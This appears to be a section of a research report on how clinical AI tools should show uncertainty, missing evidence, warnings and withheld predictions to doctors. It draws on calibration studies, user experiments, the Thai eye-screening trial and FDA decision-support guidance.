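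Developers can also ask the model how likely its answer is to be right. This works with any model, but the estimate is itself generated text and may not reflect what makes a question hard. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) describes a puzzle in which a person describes a piece and an AI has to pick it out. Adding similar-looking pieces sharply reduced the AI's accuracy but barely increased the uncertainty it reported. The AI often put most of its probability on one of the similar pieces instead of spreading it among them. A model could make the same kind of confident mistake with two patients who have similar names.

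The third method is to generate several answers and group them by meaning. Suppose that six of ten answers say in different words that the woman has no penicillin allergy, three say that she has one, and one says that the record is unclear. The entropy over these three groups is

−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.90.

Treating ten different wordings as ten different answers would give ln 10, or 2.30, and greatly overstate the disagreement. The method costs ten runs instead of one, and the software that groups the answers can make mistakes. It also can't detect an error that the model repeats every time. If the search missed a letter about an allergy, all ten answers may agree that she has none. (Answers from several different models have the same weakness when the models share their sources.)

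Studies conflict on whether asking a model for its confidence works better than using its token probabilities. In the puzzle, GPT-4.1 was right 53% of the time. Its token probabilities averaged 97%, while its stated probabilities averaged 55%. The two were about equally good at separating right choices from wrong ones. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, also cites evidence that asking can be more reliable for models trained on human feedback. But *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* reports that token probabilities were more accurate for every model tested on 2,487 exam questions, although the difference for GPT-4o was tiny. A hospital would have to compare the methods on its own questions. Each answer in these tests was a single choice, so the results may not apply to answers written in whole sentences.

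### How well calibrated current models are

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models in a preregistered study, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, but their accuracy was 79%. They were most overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. In one task, the models guessed a person's age at death and estimated the chance that their guess was within a given number of years. For the narrowest margin, one year, their estimates averaged 34%, while the true chance was about 10%.

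Calibration can vary widely between medical subjects. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) asked six models 100 multiple-choice questions in each of 20 specialties. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 had the lowest calibration errors, about 0.06, and GPT-4o had the highest, 0.127. Gemini 2.5 was the second most accurate model but the fifth best calibrated. Averaged over the models, the error was more than three times as high for social and preventive medicine (0.141) as for skin questions (0.041), a difference that can't be seen in a single overall figure.

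Calibration error can come from excess caution as well as overconfidence, and for Clef-27B on the triage cases it came from excess caution. Boie and colleagues are therefore wrong to say that a calibration error of 0.10 means confidently wrong advice in at least one decision in ten. Their prompt also asked for a score from "definitely uncertain" to "definitely certain", so the scores may not represent probabilities.

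ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested 15 models on 200 unpublished questions with four options each. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. Guessing at random and always stating 25% would score 0.1875, and lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, but five models did worse than the random guesser. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newer models, was the worst at 0.367. A hospital that switches to a smaller, cheaper version of a model therefore can't assume that its confidence is as reliable.

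Even a badly calibrated model can rank cases usefully. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra forecast its chance of solving open problems in geometry. Its forecasts for the 87 problems in the main analysis averaged 62%, but it solved only 9 (10%). It solved 4 of the 17 problems it gave at least a 75% chance, and 5 of the other 70. Part of the overconfidence comes from the design, since the model chose the problems itself and kept only those with a forecast of 50% or more. The model also made these forecasts before attempting the problems, so they may differ from its confidence in a finished answer.

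There is less evidence on clinical prose. Only a minority of the studies reviewed in *Large language models in healthcare* reported calibration. In *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, older models explaining radiology results to patients presented 88% of their most serious errors with high confidence.

### What readers infer from the wording

Most answers contain no confidence figure, so readers have to judge by the wording. Earlier research reviewed in *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) found that models rarely hedge with words such as "possibly" and choose such words inconsistently. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) report in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* that people rely on plain answers even more than on answers with phrases such as "it's definitely".

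Rathi and colleagues also prompted models to express certainty or uncertainty in each answer. When GPT-4o expressed strong certainty, it was wrong 11% of the time in English and 18% in Mandarin. It hedged more in Japanese than in English, but this did not make Japanese readers safer, because bilingual participants were more likely to ignore a hedge in Japanese. A hospital that translates its screens can't assume that "probably" will have the same effect in each language.

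The puzzle study measured how far readers' beliefs about a model's reliability differ from what the model can report about it. Poelitz and colleagues showed 210 people recorded turns in which the AI had chosen the right piece about 36% of the time. The group that saw only the AI's original messages, without the extra information given to the other groups, estimated on average a 78% chance that it was right.

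| What people saw | Accepted right choices | Accepted wrong choices |
|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79% | 78% |
| Message with a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| Description, with hedges on about half of the wrong choices | 74% | 36% |
| Description, with hedges when the AI reported high uncertainty | 60% | 50% |
| Original message and a view of the board | 65% | 30% |

The hedges in the third row worked well, but the researchers used the correct answers to place them, which no hospital could do. The fourth row is closer to what a real system could achieve. Of the 42 choices hedged in this way, 29 (69%) were wrong, compared with 64% of all choices, so the hedge carried almost no information about which choices were wrong. It still made people suspicious, and acceptance of the 13 correct choices that were hedged fell from 87% to 49%.

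The precise description is more practical. It needed no estimate of uncertainty, and it reduced acceptance of wrong choices by 21 points without affecting acceptance of right ones, because people could compare the description with the piece they had asked for. A medical answer could do the same by stating exactly what the evidence is, such as "a nurse's note lists no food allergies".

### Where to mark the uncertainty

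An interface can also mark uncertainty without changing the text. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested three ways of doing this with 192 people who had no medical occupation. Each person answered eight hard medical questions using prepared answers from GPT-4o-mini, half of which were wrong, and could also open links or search the web. One group saw no uncertainty markings. Each of the other groups saw either uncertain words shaded red (token level), a diagram scoring each step of the argument (relation level), or a single score for the whole answer.

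| Uncertainty shown for | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Final answers correct | Confidence in own answer (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% | 4.25 |
| Words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% | 4.16 |
| Steps of the argument | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% | 3.96 |
| Whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% | 4.09 |

None of the displays significantly changed accuracy. Marking words raised overall agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%, but agreement rose by about the same amount for right and wrong answers, so the benefit and harm cancelled out. Perhaps people took the unmarked words as confirmed. The shading could also understate a word's uncertainty, because the software averaged over the word's tokens. If a drug name has three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.99 and 0.99, its uncertainty is shown as 21%, although the first token had only a 50% probability.

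Showing people scores for the steps of the argument made them check outside sources less. They opened a link on 32% of questions instead of 56%, and searched the web on 25% instead of 34%. The size of the first drop is doubtful, because the paper's separate figures for right and wrong answers, 12% and 20%, don't average to 32%. People may have treated the diagram as a substitute for checking. Accuracy did not measurably fall, but the questions were hard enough that even careful checking often failed. Skipping a check matters more when the check would settle the question, as when a doctor can find the answer by opening a letter.

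Both the step scores and the whole-answer score made people less confident in their own answers, while the marks on words had no significant effect. Lower confidence might be useful if it led people to check more, but in this experiment it did not.

The three displays differed in how their scores were produced and how they looked, as well as in where they put the uncertainty. The marks on words came from token probabilities and the other scores from asking the model, and a diagram looks very different from red shading. Villavicencio and colleagues argue that each level needs its own method in practice, which is reasonable. But the experiment therefore compares three complete designs, and a different diagram might not discourage checking. They also left the scores uncalibrated, and calibrated scores could have different effects.

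### When the evidence was not found

Many systems search a set of documents and give the passages they find to a language model, which writes an answer from them. The search may miss the relevant document, or the document may be in a collection the search does not cover, such as the records of a patient's family doctor. The search may also find a document that the software cannot read, such as a scanned letter, or a readable one that does not settle the question. In each case, the model can still write "The patient has no penicillin allergy", although the passages it was given do not show this.

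What an empty search is worth depends on how much it covered. Suppose that 10% of patients like her have a penicillin allergy, and that a full search finds a record of it in 90% of those patients. After a full search finds nothing, the chance that she is allergic is

(0.10 × 0.10)/(0.10 × 0.10 + 0.90) = 1.1%.

If half of the records were unreadable or inaccessible, and the search would therefore find only 45% of allergies, the chance is 5.8%. The doctor needs a list of what was searched to tell these cases apart.

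The search program should use its own log to list the collections it searched, the dates they cover, any documents that failed to open and why, and the relevant collections it could not reach. A language model asked what it searched may make up a plausible list.

A working link shows only that a source exists, not that it supports the answer. Some participants in the experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues noticed broken or irrelevant links and concluded that the AI had made a mistake. A working link to a real nurse's note would not have alerted them, even if the note concerned a different allergy. Proof checking in mathematics has a similar limit. Khaitan and colleagues used a program to check each proof, but it can establish only that the formal statement is true, not that it matches the original conjecture. In two cases, the model had solved the problem as listed but not the problem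 that was intended.

### One answer before and after

In this invented example, each claim in the original answer had a working link to a real document.

| Original answer | What the linked source contains | Answer with disclosures |
|---|---|---|
| She has no penicillin allergy. | A nurse's note: "no known food allergies" | Penicillin allergy unknown. The only allergy note found covers food. The software could not read a scanned letter about her earlier sepsis. Open the letter, and ask her or a relative. |
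| Her kidney function is normal. | A blood test from three weeks ago | Kidney function was normal three weeks ago. No result from this visit. |
| Amoxicillin at the usual dose is suitable. | The hospital's pneumonia guideline, which excludes transplant patients | The guideline recommends amoxicillin but excludes transplant patients. Call the transplant team before choosing an antibiotic. |

A line below the new answer could read: "Searched at 02:20: hospital notes, laboratory results and guidelines. Not searched: family doctor's records." The new version contains no percentages. It takes a tired doctor longer to read, but each addition either changes what he should do next or shows how old the evidence is. None of the experiments above tested this layout.

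### Requirements for generated answers

The software should divide an answer into claims and show the passage that supports each one, with its date. If a second model checks whether the passage supports the claim, the hospital should measure how often that check is wrong. The software should label a claim without a supporting passage as unsupported, even if the model is confident, and should never change "not found" to "no".

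As with other probabilities, the hospital should check confidence figures against outcomes before showing them, and should do this separately for each model version, kind of question and specialty. The interface should make clear whether a figure applies to one claim or to the whole answer. If the hospital uses hedging words, it should tie each word to a measured range and test it in every language on its screens. It should not let the model add "possibly" without such a rule. Before turning on automatic hedges, the hospital should check that hedged claims are wrong much more often than unhedged ones.

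Current evidence gives little support for shading individual words. A short note beside a doubtful claim, naming a document to open or a question to ask, gives the doctor a way to check it. As with missing evidence, the hospital should monitor whether doctors still open the sources.

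## Choosing between a note, a warning and a withheld prediction

The software can show a message such as "lactate pending" in a corner of the screen, cover the screen with it until the doctor responds, or withhold the 15% prediction altogether. More forceful options are harder to overlook, but they take more of the doctor's time, even when the alarm is false.

### Three levels of response

A passive note demands the least effort, since it is only a line of text or an icon that the doctor can read or ignore. An interrupting warning opens on top of the doctor's work and stays there until he responds. Withholding the prediction demands the most effort, because somebody has to do the work that the prediction would have saved. A withheld prediction should therefore come with a referral to a particular person or service.

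Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening*, compared a note with a warning in a randomised trial at neurology clinics in Tennessee. A model estimated each patient's risk of attempting suicide within 30 days. In the 596 visits where the risk was at least 2%, the software randomly showed either a pop-up warning or a note in the patient summary that read "elevated suicide risk score". Clinicians who moved the cursor over the note saw the same pop-up. Clinicians decided to assess the patient's suicide risk in 42% of visits with the pop-up and 4% of visits with the note.

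The note may have had no effect. Clinicians documented an assessment in 4% of the visits with the note, compared with 8% for similar patients a year earlier, when there was no note. The earlier figure comes from a keyword search, so the comparison is rough. With the pop-up, clinicians documented an assessment in 22% of visits. They did so in only about half of the visits in which they had chosen to screen, so some may have clicked "yes" just to close the window.

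Nobody in either group had a recorded suicide attempt or suicidal thoughts in the following 30 days, so the trial can't show whether the pop-up helped patients. The pop-up also appeared in fewer than 4% of visits to the clinics, and it might work less well in a department where pop-ups are common. Still, a hospital should not rely on a passive note for anything a doctor must not miss. Notes are better suited to background information, such as how many similar patients the training data included.

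### How many warnings are real

Suppose an OOD detector checks 1,000 emergency patients, of whom 2%, or 20, are unlike the training data. It catches 80% of them, which gives 16 true warnings and 4 misses. It wrongly flags 5% of the other 980, which gives 49 false warnings. Only 16 of the 65 warnings, about one in four, are correct.

The false warnings outnumber the true ones because there are 49 ordinary patients for every unfamiliar one. The table shows how the result changes with a less sensitive detector or in a hospital that sees more unfamiliar patients.

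| Unfamiliar patients | Share caught | Ordinary patients wrongly flagged | True warnings per 1,000 | False warnings per 1,000 | Share of warnings that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 80% | 5% | 16 | 49 | 25% |
| 2% | 50% | 1% | 10 | 10 | 51% |
| 10% | 80% | 5% | 80 | 45 | 64% |

The second detector gives the doctor far fewer false warnings, but it misses 10 unfamiliar patients instead of 4.

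Whether one correct warning in four is enough depends on what the software does when it flags a patient. Suppose hiding a sound prediction does 1 unit of harm, because the doctor loses a useful estimate. Hiding the predictions for all 65 flagged patients then does 49 units of harm, because 49 of them are sound. This is worthwhile only if showing the other 16, which are unsound, would do more than about 3 units of harm each on average (49/16). A warning that leaves the prediction visible does less harm when it is false, so it is easier to justify for this detector.

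A rule such as "no transplant patients" is nearly always right when it applies, as long as the diagnosis in the record is correct. The software can therefore withhold a prediction based on such a rule, even if a statistical detector for the same problem would justify only a warning.

False alarms also add up across checks. If the checks for missing evidence, disagreement and unfamiliar cases each wrongly flag 5% of ordinary patients, and their errors are independent, about 14% will get at least one false warning (1 − 0.95³).

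### Overrides and alert fatigue

Doctors who mostly see false alarms may learn to dismiss every alarm. Much of the evidence comes from prescription alerts. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites research by Phansalkar and colleagues in which clinicians overrode a median of 87% of drug interaction warnings, with rates ranging from 49% to 96% across health systems. According to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, override rates for medication alerts can exceed 90%.

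A high override rate does not prove that clinicians have stopped paying attention. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* points out that clinicians can be justified in overriding a duplicate message or a known exception. A doctor who judged all 65 warnings in the example correctly would still override 49 of them, or 75%. Yet researchers have mostly inferred alert fatigue from overrides and response times, as *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* notes.

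Better evidence would be a finding that clinicians pay less attention as the number of alerts rises. The review *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes a British study by Slight and colleagues. Nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift overrode more of them, and reported a greater loss of vigilance, than nurses who received fewer than 10. But the study relied partly on self-reports and did not follow nurses over time, so busier wards could explain some of the difference.

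*Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* found that each additional alert made an override more likely. Fatigue could explain this, but the alerts also appeared for repeat prescriptions of painkillers that patients had already tolerated, and overriding those was often sensible.

At one large academic hospital, providers received an average of 48 alerts per admission, and a later review classed 92% of them as clinically insignificant. The hospital withdrew the system and redesigned it with more selective criteria, which cut alerts by 75% and made providers more willing to accept them. If every alert removed was insignificant, about 4 of the remaining 12 per admission were significant, compared with about 4 of 48 before.

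Nursing teams have also reduced interruptions by looking for alerts to retire or redesign. Some alerts are faulty. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a hospital alert meant to identify patients with suicidal thoughts that used diagnoses from the patient's general problem list instead of the diagnosis at admission. Correcting such a fault removes false alarms without losing useful warnings.

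Other researchers have used machine learning to predict which alerts a prescriber will dismiss, and suppress them. The review of nursing and prescribing found that this was feasible in single-site studies. It looks risky for warnings about reliability, because if a doctor dismissed warnings about transplant patients out of habit, the software would learn to hide those warnings from him.

Suppressing warnings because of facts about the patient is safer. The painkiller study suggests letting clinicians "snooze" an alert for a year, and a record that the patient has tolerated a drug before can help identify false allergy alerts. For the woman with the fever, the software need not repeat the transplant warning to the same doctor each time it recalculates her risk, but it should show the warning to the doctor who takes over in the morning.

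### Why one traffic light is not enough

Combining all the signals into one traffic light could limit interruptions, but a doctor who sees the same yellow light for every patient can't tell which response each one needs. As the four versions of the 15% risk showed, he should get a missing lactate result, ask a colleague when the models disagree, and disregard the model's prediction for a transplant patient.

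Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Careful Judge*, make a similar distinction for software that can pass cases to a person. They prove that a model's average squared error splits exactly into four parts, and they propose a different remedy for each. If a case is inherently ambiguous, the software should ask a person. It can reduce uncertainty from limited knowledge by learning from people's answers to similar cases, and it can measure and correct systematic bias. It adjusts its threshold for asking to account for the errors that remain because learning is imperfect. On four datasets, the method asked people 25% to 81% fewer questions than other methods. These remedies are for the system's developers rather than for a doctor at the bedside, but neither could tell what to do from a single uncertainty score.

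A prediction for a patient can have several problems at once, so the software needs an order of precedence. The order below is based on how each problem affects the others.

| Order | Check | Next step | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A rule excludes the patient, such as "no transplant patients" | Set the model aside and call someone who knows such patients | Withhold the prediction |
| 2 | An input is missing or invalid and could move the risk across the threshold | Get the value, then repeat all the checks | Interrupting warning |
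| 3 | A statistical detector flags the case although the inputs are valid | Look at the inputs it names, and set the model aside if the difference matters | Interrupting warning |
| 4 | The models' outputs fall on both sides of the threshold | Ask for a second judgement | Interrupting warning |
| 5 | None of these | Compare the risk with the threshold | Number, with passive notes |

The check for known exclusions comes first because no test result can make the model suitable for an excluded patient. The check for missing and invalid inputs comes before the statistical detector because a false value, such as an oxygen level of 0% from a loose sensor, can make an ordinary patient look unfamiliar.

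Disagreement comes after missing evidence because new evidence can settle the disagreement or make it unimportant. Suppose the woman had no transplant. Her lactate is unknown, with a 20% chance of being high, and the five models predict 4%, 5%, 6%, 25% and 35%. The table shows what each model might predict once her lactate is known. The last column uses the earlier method, in which each model is equally likely to be right.

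| Lactate | Five outputs | Average | Most harm that settling the conflict could save |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown | 4, 5, 6, 25, 35% | 15% | 0.20 |
| Normal | 1, 1, 2, 15, 21% | 8% | 0.01 |
| High | 16, 21, 22, 65, 91% | 43% | 0.04 |

After either result, the models' outputs still fall on both sides of the threshold, but four of the five outputs support observation if the result is normal and intervention if it is high. Resolving the disagreement could prevent 0.20 units of harm before the result and less than 0.05 after it. A senior colleague the doctor woke at 02:10 would probably have had little to add by 03:00.

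The woman in the original example does have a transplanted heart, so the first row of the precedence table applies. The software withholds the 15% prediction and refers her to the transplant team. It doesn't mention the models' disagreement, because none of the five was trained on transplant patients. Her lactate result is still worth getting because the doctors will use it in their own assessment, but the screen should not add "8% if normal, 43% if high", since those figures come from the same unsuitable models.

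### The case for one summary

The argument for a single coloured light is that a doctor with twelve patients and an ambulance at the door can read it in a fraction of a second but has no time for five checks. FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), draft guidance from the US regulator of medical devices, advises developers to consider when additional information may detract from understanding.

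The software can run the checks itself and show only the first message that applies. The doctor then reads one summary, which gives an action instead of a level of concern. "Do not use this score. Call the transplant team" takes slightly longer to read than a yellow light, but the doctor doesn't have to work out why the light is yellow. The other messages can stay hidden behind a click until someone has dealt with the first.

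A single colour may be enough when the reader has only one decision to make. On a list of forty patients, a coloured mark can help a nurse decide which record to open first, and the record can show the reason. A hospital would need to compare the two designs under real time pressure. The comparison would need to include patients whose first message is a false alarm, because a false alarm could distract the doctor from a real problem.

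### Coverage and selective risk

Once a system can abstain, its error rate no longer describes its performance. Researchers therefore report two figures:

- Coverage is the share of all cases that the system answers.
- Selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong.

If a system answers 900 of 1,000 cases and gets 45 of those 900 wrong, its coverage is 90% and its selective risk is 5%. Systems commonly control both figures by answering only when the model's highest probability reaches a set threshold. Raising the threshold reduces coverage, and it also reduces selective risk if the model's least certain answers are most often wrong.

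Developers can also train a model to abstain. *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering* (Chandrasekaran, 2026) describes a company's own model that answers YES, NO or TBD ("to be decided"). The model learned to answer TBD from examples with too little evidence for YES or NO. It gave the correct answer in 83% of 44,597 test cases and was weakest on TBD. A TBD case can go to a person, to a program that collects more evidence or to another fallback, but the label alone doesn't show which of these would help.

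Chandrasekaran argues that an unnecessary TBD often does less harm than an unjustified YES or NO, because it usually only leads to a review. This is plausible where a reviewer is available, but favouring TBD can encourage developers to withhold predictions in difficult cases and report the low error rate on the rest.

The FDA illustrates the problem with two hypothetical devices that detect a skin disease in phone photographs. Before diagnosis, each device uses a filter to discard photographs it classes as poor quality. Device A's filter is stricter and discards some good photographs of difficult cases. This makes device A look more accurate than device B, although both use the same diagnostic model.

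Suppose the model is wrong on 5% of 800 easy photographs and 40% of 200 difficult ones. Both filters discard only difficult photographs.

| | Device A | Device B |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs discarded | 150 | 20 |
| Coverage | 85% | 98% |
| Wrong answers | 60 | 112 |
| Selective risk | 7.1% | 11.4% |
| Error rate if every discarded photograph counts as an error | 21.0% | 13.2% |

Without a filter, the model would be wrong on 12% of the photographs. The FDA recommends checking what share of cases the filter discards and repeating the analysis under the worst-case assumption in the last row. That assumption is harsh if the filter rejects only photographs too blurred for anyone to read. To check this, a developer could ask specialists to read the discarded photographs and report how many they could diagnose.

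### Rejected images in Thailand

An early trial of Google's eye-screening software in Thailand is a well-known example of the drawbacks of withholding a prediction. Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, and Thailand had about 200 retinal specialists for 4.5 million people with diabetes. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the images to a specialist, who could take up to ten weeks to reply. The software could give a result in less than ten minutes. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses who used the software at eleven clinics.

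To protect its accuracy, the software rejected images below a certain quality. Many clinics had poor lighting, and nurses sometimes screened dozens of patients an hour, so the software rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for those who had no car or could not take time off work. Nurses were frustrated when they could see no sign of disease in a rejected image, and some spent time retaking or editing it. Each upload took 60 to 90 seconds, as Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests* reports, so another attempt delayed waiting patients.

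It was a mistake to send every patient with a rejected image elsewhere, even if the software could not have read those images reliably. *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) describes how the team changed this during the study. Eye specialists reviewed the rejected images with the patients' records and decided who needed a referral. The software still withheld its prediction, but patients did not have to travel for this review.

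A later study at nine Thai sites shows why accuracy should not be reported alone. Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022) found in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* that the software detected sight-threatening disease with 94.7% accuracy, about the same as the specialists who checked its work. Of the 7,651 patients, 31.5% were referred, a figure that combines referrals for eye disease, poor vision and unreadable images. A clinic planning appointments would need the number for each reason.

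Clinics without specialists may also get the most rejections. A Temple University study, reported by MDedge, found that photographs from primary care were three times as likely to be unusable as those from eye clinics, where trained photographers took them. Coverage could therefore average 90% overall but be much lower in the places that automated screening is meant to help.

A referral protects only the patients who follow it up. In *Diabetic retinopathy screening with automated retinal image analysis*, 29.4% of 180 patients at a clinic in a low-income area got an inconclusive result. Only 55.4% of the patients referred to an eye doctor went within a year, though that was three times the clinic's historical rate. The study seems to have counted inconclusive results as abnormal, since its reported specificity of 65.7% (the share of healthy patients the test cleared) matches 88 clear results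 among 134 patients. Counting them this way is stricter than leaving them out, and closer to what the patients experienced.

### What doctors do when the prediction is hidden

Developers often estimate the benefit of withholding a prediction by assuming that a doctor who gets none will decide as if there were no AI. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption with 259 clinicians who treat patients with acute respiratory failure. The condition has three common causes (pneumonia, heart failure and a chronic lung disease). Each cause has its own treatment, and a patient can have more than one cause.

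Each clinician judged nine cases based on real patients, the first three without AI. For the other six, half the clinicians saw a score for every cause, including wrong scores. The other half saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of each wrong score, but still saw the other scores. The table covers only the causes for which the researchers had classed the prediction as potentially harmful.

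| | No AI | Harmful predictions shown | Harmful predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment decisions that were correct | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treated although the patient did not have the condition | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Not treated although the patient had the condition | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions prevented the extra needless treatments, but clinicians still failed to treat about as many ill patients as when they saw wrong predictions. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took a missing score to mean that the condition was absent, although everyone in that group had confirmed that a missing score did not mean this. Others may have concentrated on the conditions whose scores they could see.

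The consequences of withholding predictions look worse when a missed treatment does more harm than a needless one. As before, a missed treatment counts as 4 units of harm and a needless one as 1. For 100 patients with a condition and 100 without it, the total harm is 164 units without AI, 219 with wrong predictions and 209 with withheld ones. Withholding therefore removes only 10 of the 55 units that the wrong predictions added.

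In the experiment, the cases without AI always came first, so tiredness could explain part of the later decline. The researchers also compared each AI group only with the cases without AI, so the difference between 50% and 55% could be chance. But the experiment made abstention look better than it would be in practice, because the researchers used the true diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide. Only about 11% of the withheld predictions were correct. With the OOD detector in the earlier example, 75% of the flags would be false alarms.

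Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool, but by only 2 points among those who had. This suggests training could help, but the experienced clinicians were also older and more likely to be physicians. An earlier experiment by Bondi and colleagues, on a wildlife conservation task, found that having the AI defer to people reduced the harm from its inaccurate predictions. Its participants saw either all of the AI's output or none, so they could not mistake one missing score among several for a negative result.

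A message about a withheld prediction should therefore make clear that a missing estimate doesn't mean low risk. For the woman with the fever, it could read, "No risk estimate is shown because the training data included no heart transplant patients. Her risk may be high. Assess her yourself and call the transplant team." If the software predicts several conditions and withholds one prediction, that condition should stay on the list, marked "not assessed".

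### Asking a second person

When the doctor and the model disagree, the hospital can ask another doctor to decide. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) studies a fixed rule of this kind, called a hybrid confirmation tree. A person and an AI judge the case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person judges the case and the majority wins.

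Suppose each person is right with probability h and the AI with probability a, and their errors are independent. The tree is then right with probability

ha + h(1 − a)h + (1 − h)ah.

The terms cover the cases where the first person and the AI are both right, where only the first person is right and the second person agrees, and where only the AI is right and the second person agrees. If h is 80% and a is 85%, the total is 68% + 9.6% + 13.6%, or about 91%. The second person has to judge 29% of the cases.

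Berger and colleagues applied the rule to ten existing datasets with more than 41,000 human judgements, including diagnoses of skin cancer, detection of faked videos and predictions of rearrest. In all ten, the rule was more accurate than people who received AI advice, by 4.45 percentage points overall. It needed the second person in 22% to 49% of cases. In a further 16 comparisons with AI advice that included an explanation, the rule did better in 11 and worse in 3. All three were on a task where people without help did barely better than chance.

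The tree did better mainly because people usually kept their first answer. When the AI was right and contradicted that answer, they adopted the AI's answer only 34% of the time, while a second person who judged the case separately agreed with the AI 71% of the time. But when the AI was wrong and the first person was right, people with advice kept their correct answer 80% of the time, while the second person supported it only 47% of the time. The tree still did better overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases.

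These results are calculations from existing judgements, and nobody ran the tree in a clinic. The second person in the data did not know there was a conflict. A senior doctor called in the middle of the night will know, and may also hear which answer came from the machine. To keep the judgement independent, the first doctor should present the patient's findings and hold back both answers until the senior doctor has decided.

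The tree did better than advice when the second person was of average or high skill, and worse when that person was among the least accurate. A hospital could therefore let junior doctors see patients first and reserve senior doctors for the conflicts. The second person can still be wrong. Zhang and colleagues assume the human reviewer is always right, so their guarantee limits only how often the final decision differs from the reviewer's answer.

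The tree also suits only patients for whom the model is reliable. In the formula above, the tree is better than a single doctor only if the AI is right more than half the time. If the AI's accuracy fell to 30% on an unfamiliar group of patients, its wrong predictions would still count as votes, and the tree would be right about 74% of the time, compared with 80% for a single doctor. For the woman with the transplant, the hospital should leave the model out of the vote and ask a transplant specialist.

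## What regulators ask these interfaces to show

Most laws and guidance on decision software deal with disclosures that describe the product and are the same for every patient, such as a note on page 40 of the manual that accuracy in transplant patients is unknown. Few deal with disclosures shown alongside an individual prediction, such as the same note next to a transplant patient's 15% risk, and those that do are mostly recommendations.

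### The FDA's guidance on decision support

In December 2016, the US Congress excluded some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device, so the FDA doesn't regulate it as one. To qualify, the software must meet four criteria. The fourth requires that health professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

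The criteria are law. The FDA explains how it interprets them in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which is final guidance but not binding. The agency issued it on 6 January and reissued it with a minor correction on 29 January. To meet the fourth criterion, it recommends four kinds of information:

1. the software's purpose, intended users and intended patients
2. the inputs it needs, how to obtain them and how good they must be
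3. how developers built and tested the algorithm, in enough detail for clinicians to judge whether the data represent their own patients
4. relevant facts about the individual patient, including unknowns such as "missing, corrupted, or unexpected input data values"

Developers can put the first three in the software or in its labelling, which includes the manual. The FDA recommends putting the fourth in the software's output, alongside the individual prediction. Developers may use another approach if it also lets clinicians review the basis for the software's recommendation.

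In one of the FDA's examples, a program lists treatments for kidney failure and indicates whether any expected information was missing from the patient's record. In another, a program uses the daily step counts of a patient with chronic lung disease to suggest follow-up. It compares the patient with others of similar age and disease severity, and flags days without data and large variations between days. A doctor who sees that half the days have no data can ask whether the patient was ill or left the step counter at home.

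A third program suggests follow-up after a mammogram. It fails the fourth criterion because it doesn't make clear which information it took from the record or which variables most influenced its recommendations. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites, but it gives no breakdown of those cases by site, breast density or ethnicity. The FDA would therefore regulate it as a device.

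The agency also warns against information overload and recommends putting the information most relevant to the decision first, with more detail available as needed. This fits the layered displays proposed earlier, although the FDA does not specify a layout. According to Mondaq's *FDA "Cuts Red Tape" On Clinical Decision Support Software And Wearable Products* (2026), the test is the same whether or not the software uses AI. Mondaq also expects the new policy on wearable products to let more AI tools reach clinicians without FDA review. No FDA reviewer would check before release whether those tools tell users about missing data.

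### Time-critical decisions

The woman's deterioration score would probably not qualify for the exclusion, no matter how much information its screen showed. The FDA considers that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions does not meet the fourth criterion, because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the recommendation. The agency gives sepsis alarms as an example of software that still counts as a device.

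The FDA bases its reasoning on automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on suggestions from an automated system. This bias can lead people to follow wrong advice, or to fail to act because the system didn't prompt them. The agency expects the bias to increase when people have to act urgently.

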